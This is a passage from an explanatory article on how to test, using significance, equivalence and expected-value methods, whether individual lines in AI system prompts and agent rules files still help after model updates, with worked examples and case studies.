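- The provider releases a new model, or a familiar name starts to refer to a different one. Dhuri's plan specified gpt-5.6-sol, but the command didn't name a model, so Codex CLI used gpt-6.1-sol.
- An update to the harness changes the tools or the way it shortens long conversations.
- Somebody edits or deletes a related line, such as A in the case of B.
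- The facts behind the instruction change. If the shop moves its policy pages, E may produce links to pages that no longer exist.
- The mix of messages changes, for example because a new product causes more refund disputes.

Models may not compensate for an outdated instruction. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects whose rules files contradicted the existing code. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the file in 90% of their choices, even when they noticed the conflict. Adding one sentence that gave the code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%.

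A result is easier to reuse if it is stored with the names of the model and harness that produced it. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that without both names, nobody can attribute a difference in results to the model or the harness. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule.

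Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran a retest on Sonnet 5.5 by replaying five tasks that had once gone wrong, each three times with the fix and three times without it. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The model finished four of the tasks, and in three of these the old mistake didn't return even without the fix. It declined the fifth task every time because another rule required it to postpone inessential work when a deadline was near.

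Three runs without a mistake are weak evidence that the model won't make it, since the Wilson interval allows a failure rate of up to 56%. Other models made the original mistakes, so the replay also can't show that an upgrade fixed them. A replay is better at finding rules that are still necessary. For example, the fourth mistake returned in all three runs without its fix, an automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

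### A cheap check after a model update

According to Wu, Anthropic runs its whole set of evaluations on every new model, so that the new model can directly replace the old one. These evaluations show whether the new model performs better, but not whether each line of the prompt still helps. For example, the shop's success rate might rise from 80% to 88% after an update, when it would have risen to 91% without A in the prompt.

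The shop can rerun only the comparisons where a change would matter most.

| Version compared with the complete prompt | Messages | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Without K | 50 that mention self-harm | 100 |
| Without D | 100 that demand a refund | 200 |
| Without A | 400 ordinary messages | 800 |
| Without B and F | The same 400 | 400 |

K and D are on the list because a missed crisis or an improper promise can do serious harm, and A because its effect depended so much on other lines. B and F had little effect on the old model, so one version of the prompt that omits both is enough to check for a large change, unless their effects on the new model cancel out. This version needs only 400 new responses because responses to the same messages with the complete prompt are already available. The whole check costs $75 for 1,500 responses at 5 cents each, compared with $280 for the 5,600 responses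 of a full experiment.

The check reliably detects only large effects. It would find a 20-point effect of D about 95% of the time, but a 3-point effect of A only about a quarter of the time. If the old gain from removing A was 3 ± 1 points, the new estimate would have to differ from it by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A difference that large would justify a full experiment on the new model. If the old model is still available, the shop should also run it on the same messages, because the messages or the grader may have changed since the original test.

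## How much evidence should decide whether an instruction stays

Many tests of a single line find no significant effect, and it is tempting to delete the line. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The test found no significant effect.
2. A line without a significant effect has no effect worth having.
3. The response measured everything the line is for.
4. A line that does nothing is better deleted.

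The second premise depends on the power of the test. Suppose half of a prompt's lines each raise the success rate by 3 points and the other half have no effect. A test on 400 messages detects a 3-point effect only about a quarter of the time, so a line with no detected effect still has a 44% chance of being useful, down from 50% before the test. With 80% power, that chance would fall to 17%.

The third premise is false for D ("Never promise a refund"), which is meant to prevent promises, not to solve more problems. Even when the experiment measures the right outcome, the result applies only to the prompt tested. For example, A seems nearly useless as long as B is in the prompt.

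The fourth premise is usually true, but deleting a line saves very little money. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, a ten-token line costs $3 over 100,000 conversations.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An *equivalence test* reverses the null hypothesis, as the test Yu and colleagues used did. Experimenters use it to check whether they can rule out an effect as large as the *equivalence margin*, the largest effect they decided in advance was too small to matter.

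With a margin of 2 points, the shop runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The first checks whether the shop can rule out that the line adds 2 points or more, and the second does the same for a loss of 2 points or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. To delete the line safely, the shop needs only the first test, which is called a *non-inferiority test*.

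H ("Do not use bullet lists") is a good candidate. The factorial experiment estimated its main effect at −2.3 points, and partial pooling reduced the estimate to −1.5. Both estimates average over prompts that the shop would never use, so the shop tests the complete prompt with and without H on the same 3,300 messages. This gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The table shows three possible results.

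| Estimated effect of H (points) | 90% interval | Ordinary p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | 0.71 | Negligible |
| +3.5 | 2.2 to 4.8 | below 0.001 | Useful |
| +1.2 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 0.13 | Undecided |

Neither an estimate of +0.3 nor one of +1.2 is significant in an ordinary test, but only +0.3 shows that the shop can delete H without losing 2 points. In a larger experiment, an effect can be both significant and negligible. For example, an estimate of +1.0 with a standard error of 0.4 has an interval from 0.3 to 1.7, which excludes zero but stays below 2.

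If H has no effect, an equivalence test needs about 4,500 messages for 80% power, and a non-inferiority test needs about 3,250. If H actually adds 1 point, the non-inferiority test needs about 13,000, because the true effect is then half as far from the margin.

Margins also add up. If the shop tests lines separately and approves ten for deletion, each with a 2-point margin, deleting all ten could cause a drop of up to 20 points even if the lines don't interact. The shortened prompt therefore needs its own test against the original.

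A 2-point margin isn't negligible, because it allows a loss of 2,000 solved problems in 100,000 conversations to save $3 in tokens. If a solved problem is worth $1, the instruction pays for its tokens once it adds 0.003 points, but a test with that margin would take more than a billion messages. In practice, the margin is a compromise between the smallest difference that matters and the smallest the shop can test for. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by subtracting a charge for tokens from each score, so their margin applied to the benefit after that charge.

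### Three positions on the burden of proof

One position is that an instruction should stay only if a test shows that it helps. *Preventing Revictimization Through a Web-Based Intervention for Primary Caregivers*, the plan for a trial with families of children in care, takes a similar approach. If none of the program's four components has a significant main effect on revictimization, the researchers will choose the more cost-effective version of each. Such a rule helps keep prompts from growing, but if the test is underpowered, it will also remove many useful instructions. In the earlier example with five useful instructions, deleting everything without a significant effect lowered performance by 4.8 points on average, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

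The opposite position is that an instruction stays until somebody shows it is useless. The person who wrote it may have been responding to a real failure, and deleting it could bring that failure back. But running non-inferiority tests on all 39 lines of a typical configuration file would take 130,000 responses, or $6,500 at 5 cents each, and would still leave a fifth of the useless lines in place. This position also protects lines that nobody tested before adding them.

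Both positions use a fixed error rate, whatever the stakes. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) criticize the 5% convention because it doesn't account for the costs that policymakers have to weigh. The third position is to choose the option with the higher expected value, whatever the p-value. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) applies this kind of decision-making approach to evaluating medical technologies. Under this rule, uncertainty affects whether to collect more data, but it isn't a reason to keep or delete a line.

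The main objection to the expected-value rule is that it requires a prior and a value for every outcome, and a maintainer who dislikes an instruction can adjust both to justify removing it. Writing them down before the test reduces that risk. The rule also sets no limit on false findings, so a team using it will make more mistakes, although most of them will be small.

### How health researchers choose components

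Researchers who design health programs face the same choice. Many use the *multiphase optimization strategy*, in which they test a program's components in an experiment, often a factorial one, before assembling the final program. According to *Studies Using the Multiphase Optimization Strategy in Digital Mental Health*, they set a minimum important effect size, drop the components that don't reach it, and choose the best combination of the rest.

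*A factorial experiment grounded in the multiphase optimization strategy*, the plan for a trial among people who inject drugs, distinguishes two ways of using the results. In the *conclusion-priority perspective*, the team keeps only significant components. The plan's objection is that a non-significant component may have no effect or an effect that the trial missed. In the *decision-priority perspective*, the team chooses the best package it can build with the data it has, and may drop a significant component that adds too little for its cost. *Investigating the added effects of guidance in digital psychological self-care*, a plan for a trial on alcohol problems, therefore weighs clinicians' time along with the effect on drinking. The researchers will then test the chosen package in a conventional randomized trial.

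*Decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy* (Green, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applied an expected-value rule to a leaflet about a breast cancer drug. In the original trial, 1,603 women each read one of 32 versions, which varied five components: diagrams of how the drug works, charts of its benefits, detailed figures on side effects, answers to common concerns, and quotes and pictures from survivors.

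An earlier analysis screened the components by their effect on beliefs about the drug and kept four of the five, dropping only the side-effect figures. On the same outcome, the expected-value rule kept only the diagrams, charts and survivors' quotes. Green and colleagues then added knowledge and satisfaction as outcomes, with weights of 0.6 for beliefs, 0.3 for knowledge and 0.1 for satisfaction. With these weights, the best leaflet contained only the side-effect figures and the survivors' quotes.

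| Components included in full | Expected value (0 to 1) | Rank of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, survivors | 0.668 | 1 |
| Diagrams, benefits, survivors | 0.654 | 2 |
| All five | 0.607 | 4 |
| Diagrams, side effects, survivors | 0.403 | 29 |
| None | 0.330 | 32 |

Adding diagrams to the best leaflet apparently makes it one of the worst. Green and colleagues suggest this is because some components work against each other, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Each version had only 38 to 63 readers, and the analysis used priors too wide to shrink the estimates much, so the highest of the 32 estimates is very prone to overestimation (the winner's curse).

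The same leaflet ranked first under every set of weights the researchers tried that counted all three outcomes and weighted beliefs at least as heavily as knowledge, and knowledge at least as heavily as satisfaction. When satisfaction outweighed knowledge, the second leaflet in the table ranked first. Two of the researchers set the initial weights, and they acknowledge that patients or clinicians might have chosen differently. They also warn against calling the omitted components "inactive", since versions with and without a component may differ very little.

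Simulations give better evidence about the method because the true effects are known. *A posterior expected value approach to decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy* (Strayhorn, Collins and Vanness, 2024) found that choosing components by expected value beat threshold screening "modestly but consistently". Both did much better than choosing components at random or including all of them.

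### The expected-value rule for four instructions

For a system prompt, the rule is to keep a line if

b × v > t + d + i

Here b is the expected benefit per response, such as the increase in the chance of solving the problem, and v is the value of that benefit. The costs per response are t for tokens, d for delay and i for interference, meaning any harm that b doesn't already include. The estimate of b should already be shrunk by pooling or a prior to offset the winner's curse.

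Suppose again that the shop expects 100,000 conversations before the next revision, with one reply each, and values a solved problem at $1. Output tokens cost $15 per million. Delay is negligible for these four lines, though it could matter for instruction I ("Recheck calculations"), which makes the model do extra work.

| Instruction | Expected effect over 100,000 conversations | Decision | What would reverse it |
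|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,700 fewer problems solved, 5,000 more short replies | Delete | A short reply is worth 34 cents more than a long one |
| D | 400 fewer improper promises, 800 fewer problems solved | Keep | An improper promise costs less than $2 |
| H | 900 more problems solved | Keep | H does harm after all (12% chance) |
| K | 38 more suitable replies in a crisis, 500 more odd replies | Keep | A suitable reply in a crisis is worth less than $13 |

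The figure for A comes from the earlier test on 500 messages. Combining that test's data with the prior gave an estimated loss of 1.7 points. A also saves about ten output tokens per reply, or $15 in total, which hardly affects the result.

Suppose that 2% of customers demand a refund and that D prevents an improper promise in 20% of those conversations. If each promise costs the shop $30, D saves $12,000. The pooled estimate of D's main effect is a loss of about 800 solved problems, so a shop that looked only at problems solved would have deleted it.

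Suppose the direct test of H gave +1.2 points, an undecided result. The earlier pooled estimate of −1.5 is still some evidence, although a main effect may differ from a leave-one-out effect by perhaps 2 points. Combining the two results gives +0.9 ± 0.7 points. The shop keeps H based on this estimate, but would delete it under a rule that required significance.

Deciding whether to keep K doesn't require an exact dollar value for a missed crisis. If an odd reply is as bad as an unsolved problem, K is worth keeping as long as a suitable reply to somebody in danger is worth more than $13. Kaivanto and Kwon describe the precautionary principle as a special case of decision theory, in which the best policy is to intervene whatever the evidence in the individual case. The decision about K comes close to this special case.

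An extra line can cost far more by interfering with other instructions than it does in tokens. If every extra line weakens D by 1 point, a line that does nothing else leads to 20 more improper promises, which cost $600, while its tokens cost $3. The case for a shorter prompt therefore depends mostly on whether extra lines actually weaken other instructions.

### When another experiment is worth its price

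As in the decision about when to stop testing A, the shop can compare the expected gain from a better decision about H with the cost of the responses, which are 5 cents each.

| Experiment on H | Estimate beforehand (points) | Expected value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 messages | −1.5 ± 2.2 | $191 | $80 |
| 3,300 messages | −1.5 ± 2.2 | $278 | $330 |
| 3,300 more after the undecided result | +0.9 ± 0.7 | $9 | $330 |

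The 3,300-message test was larger than the decision justified, and 800 messages would have been better. Repeating the large test would be a waste, because even perfect knowledge of H's effect would now be worth only $44. For a shop with ten million conversations, the repeat would be worth about $900, which would justify running it.

A more precise estimate of problems solved has almost no value for D, because D would have to lower that figure by 12 points to cancel its benefit. The shop should instead check whether D prevents promises. Answering a hundred messages that demand a refund, both with and without D, costs only $10.

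### Instructions with rare triggers

A test on ordinary traffic will almost certainly miss K's effect, and a lack of failures there is little evidence either way. If one message in a thousand mentions self-harm, a random sample of 300 messages has a 74% chance of containing none.

By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could therefore still be about 1%. The Wilson interval used earlier requires about 380 trials for the same limit, because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% at each end.

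The rule also applies to how often the trigger occurs. If the shop searches 3,000 past conversations and finds no mention of self-harm, the subject could still come up in one conversation in a thousand.

To test K, the shop has to collect messages that contain the trigger, either from past conversations, from people with relevant experience, or by having a model produce variants. The messages should differ in more than wording. The shop should run each one with and without K, because a recent model may offer a crisis line without being told to. It also needs near misses, such as a customer saying a parcel will be "the death of me", to measure how often K causes odd replies.

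Suppose the model gives a suitable reply to all 300 messages even without K. Its failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean one missed crisis in 100,000 conversations. If K prevented that miss but caused 500 odd replies, preventing it would cost the shop about $500. Many owners would still keep K, but they would have good reason to look for a wording that causes fewer odd replies.

### Lines kept for legal or public reasons

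Some lines have a purpose other than changing the replies. A contract may require the shop to instruct its assistant in a certain way, or the shop may have published its prompt as a statement of policy. Deleting such a line could break the contract or look like a change of policy even if every reply stayed the same, so an experiment that compares replies can't show that the line is useless.

The shop can leave these lines out of its search for deletions, but it should still test them. If lawyers rely on D to prevent refund promises and D doesn't prevent them, the shop needs a stronger safeguard. If a required line does harm, the shop may be able to reword it to meet the same obligation with less harm. It should record the obligation next to the line so that a later maintainer doesn't delete it after a poor test result.

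### What Anthropic's 80% cut supports

When Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, it reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". This is reasonable evidence that the shorter prompt as a whole doesn't greatly harm these models' coding ability. It doesn't establish that the two prompts perform equally well, because Anthropic published no margin, sample size or interval. Earlier in the year, several weeks of evaluations at the company hadn't detected the harm from the length limit.

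The evaluations may also not have measured the behavior that some of the deleted lines were meant to control. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. Unwanted comments and documents don't make code fail its tests. Cat Wu told Willison that the team mainly optimizes for capability, meaning whether Claude fixes the bugs and passes the tests. The team was still building evaluations for behaviors that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue, and coverage was "not 100%".

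Other rules were meant to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files. By the rule of three, even after 1,000 coding tasks without a wrongly deleted file, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is a lot for a heavily used product.

There is also a case for the cut apart from the evaluations. Wu said that the team had found instructions that were right about 90% of the time. Suppose that without such a rule, an older model makes the mistake the rule is meant to prevent in 40% of the requests where the rule is right. Adding the rule then improves 36% of all requests and may spoil up to 10%, the requests where it is wrong. If a newer model makes the mistake only 5% of the time, the rule improves 4.5% of requests and may still spoil up to 10%. The same instruction can therefore be worth keeping for one model and deleting for another, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision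 to leave the full prompt in place for older models.

The three positions lead to different judgments of the cut. Someone who wants proof that an instruction helps before keeping it would approve, since the deleted lines had no measurable benefit. Someone who wants proof that an instruction is useless before deleting it would ask for a margin and for tests of the behaviors that the lines governed. Under the expected-value rule, the cut looks sensible for ordinary style rules, because Anthropic had found that conflicting instructions make Claude think harder before it acts. Lines against rare and serious failures would need separate tests.

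OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, also favors leaner system prompts. In a sample of internal coding runs, they raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. These figures suggest that a long prompt can do harm, but the quoted passage gives no sample size. The advice also covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so it doesn't show which kind of text was responsible.

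### Removing many lines together

Anthropic's result applies to the deleted lines as a set, so it doesn't show that each line was useless. In the earlier experiment with A, E and I, the complete prompt solved 80% of problems, and so did the prompt without A and E. Deleting A alone raised the rate to 83%, which means A was harmful and E was useful. A team that compared only the first two versions would see no difference and might delete both lines, losing the benefit of E.

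Testing lines one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it misses the loss from deleting a redundant pair such as A and B. The decision to ship a shorter prompt should therefore rest on a joint test, which includes all the interactions among the deleted lines. To find out whether any of those lines should be restored, Anthropic could group them into a few topics and add the topics back in a factorial design, which would take 16 versions of the prompt for four topics.

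As part of the cut, Anthropic also replaced the rules about comments with one line, "Write code that reads like the surrounding code". It moved the instructions for verification and code review into *skills*, files that the agent loads when a task requires them, and moved advice on using tools into the tools' own descriptions. The evaluations therefore compared two ways of arranging the instructions, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a developer only deleted 80% of a prompt. Anthropic also offers a command, /doctor, that helps users shorten their own instruction files, but its evaluations of the Claude Code prompt give no direct evidence about a line in somebody else's file.

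A skill is a third option for instructions with rare triggers, since it takes up little space until the agent needs it, but the agent may fail to load it. Moving K into a skill would make sense only if the assistant reliably recognized messages about self-harm, which the shop would also have to test.

The preference for short prompts may not last. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar said prompts were short at first, grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again. A team that archives the lines it deletes can easily test them again on a later model.

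### Rules that outlive the failures behind them

The October 2026 case study by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi shows how obsolete rules can accumulate. It covers one personal repository that three AI agent tools edited under shared rules, and records 118 failures, most of them within six weeks. Of these, 23 led to a new or changed written rule, and 38 led to code, such as an automatic check. The other 57 only required correcting the affected document.

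Nothing in the system removed rules that had stopped being useful, and the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A length limit shortened the main file, but rules moved into other files. Pruning by hand then reduced the total to 11,877 words, but three weeks later it had risen to 15,122.

Three old mistakes didn't return in the replay on Sonnet 5.5, but only one of these cases tested whether a written rule was still necessary. That rule told the model to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and the model did so in all three runs without the rule. In another case, the researcher removed an automatic check for em-dashes but left a written ban on them in place, so the model may have been obeying the ban. The third fix blocked a destructive command, but the model never tried it, with or without the block.

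The em-dash case also shows a danger in retiring rules automatically. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests that after a model upgrade, software should replay the task behind each lesson without that lesson and archive written rules that no longer change the outcome. If two rules are redundant, removing either one alone may change nothing, so the software might archive both. It should therefore replay the tasks once more with all the retired rules missing.

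Some rules may never have worked. One rule, added after the agent predicted hours for quick jobs, told it to give realistic estimates of running time. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated by at least a factor of two in two of three runs with the rule and in two of three without it. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether the rule works, but a rule like this may need better wording or a code check instead of a retest after every upgrade.

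Replaying 300 sessions without a given rule would cost only about $35, at about 12 cents a session. If none of them failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% for that task. That may be more evidence than anyone needs to remove a ban on em-dashes, where a mistake is easy to fix, but too little to remove a rule that protects unsaved work, especially if all 300 sessions repeat the same task.
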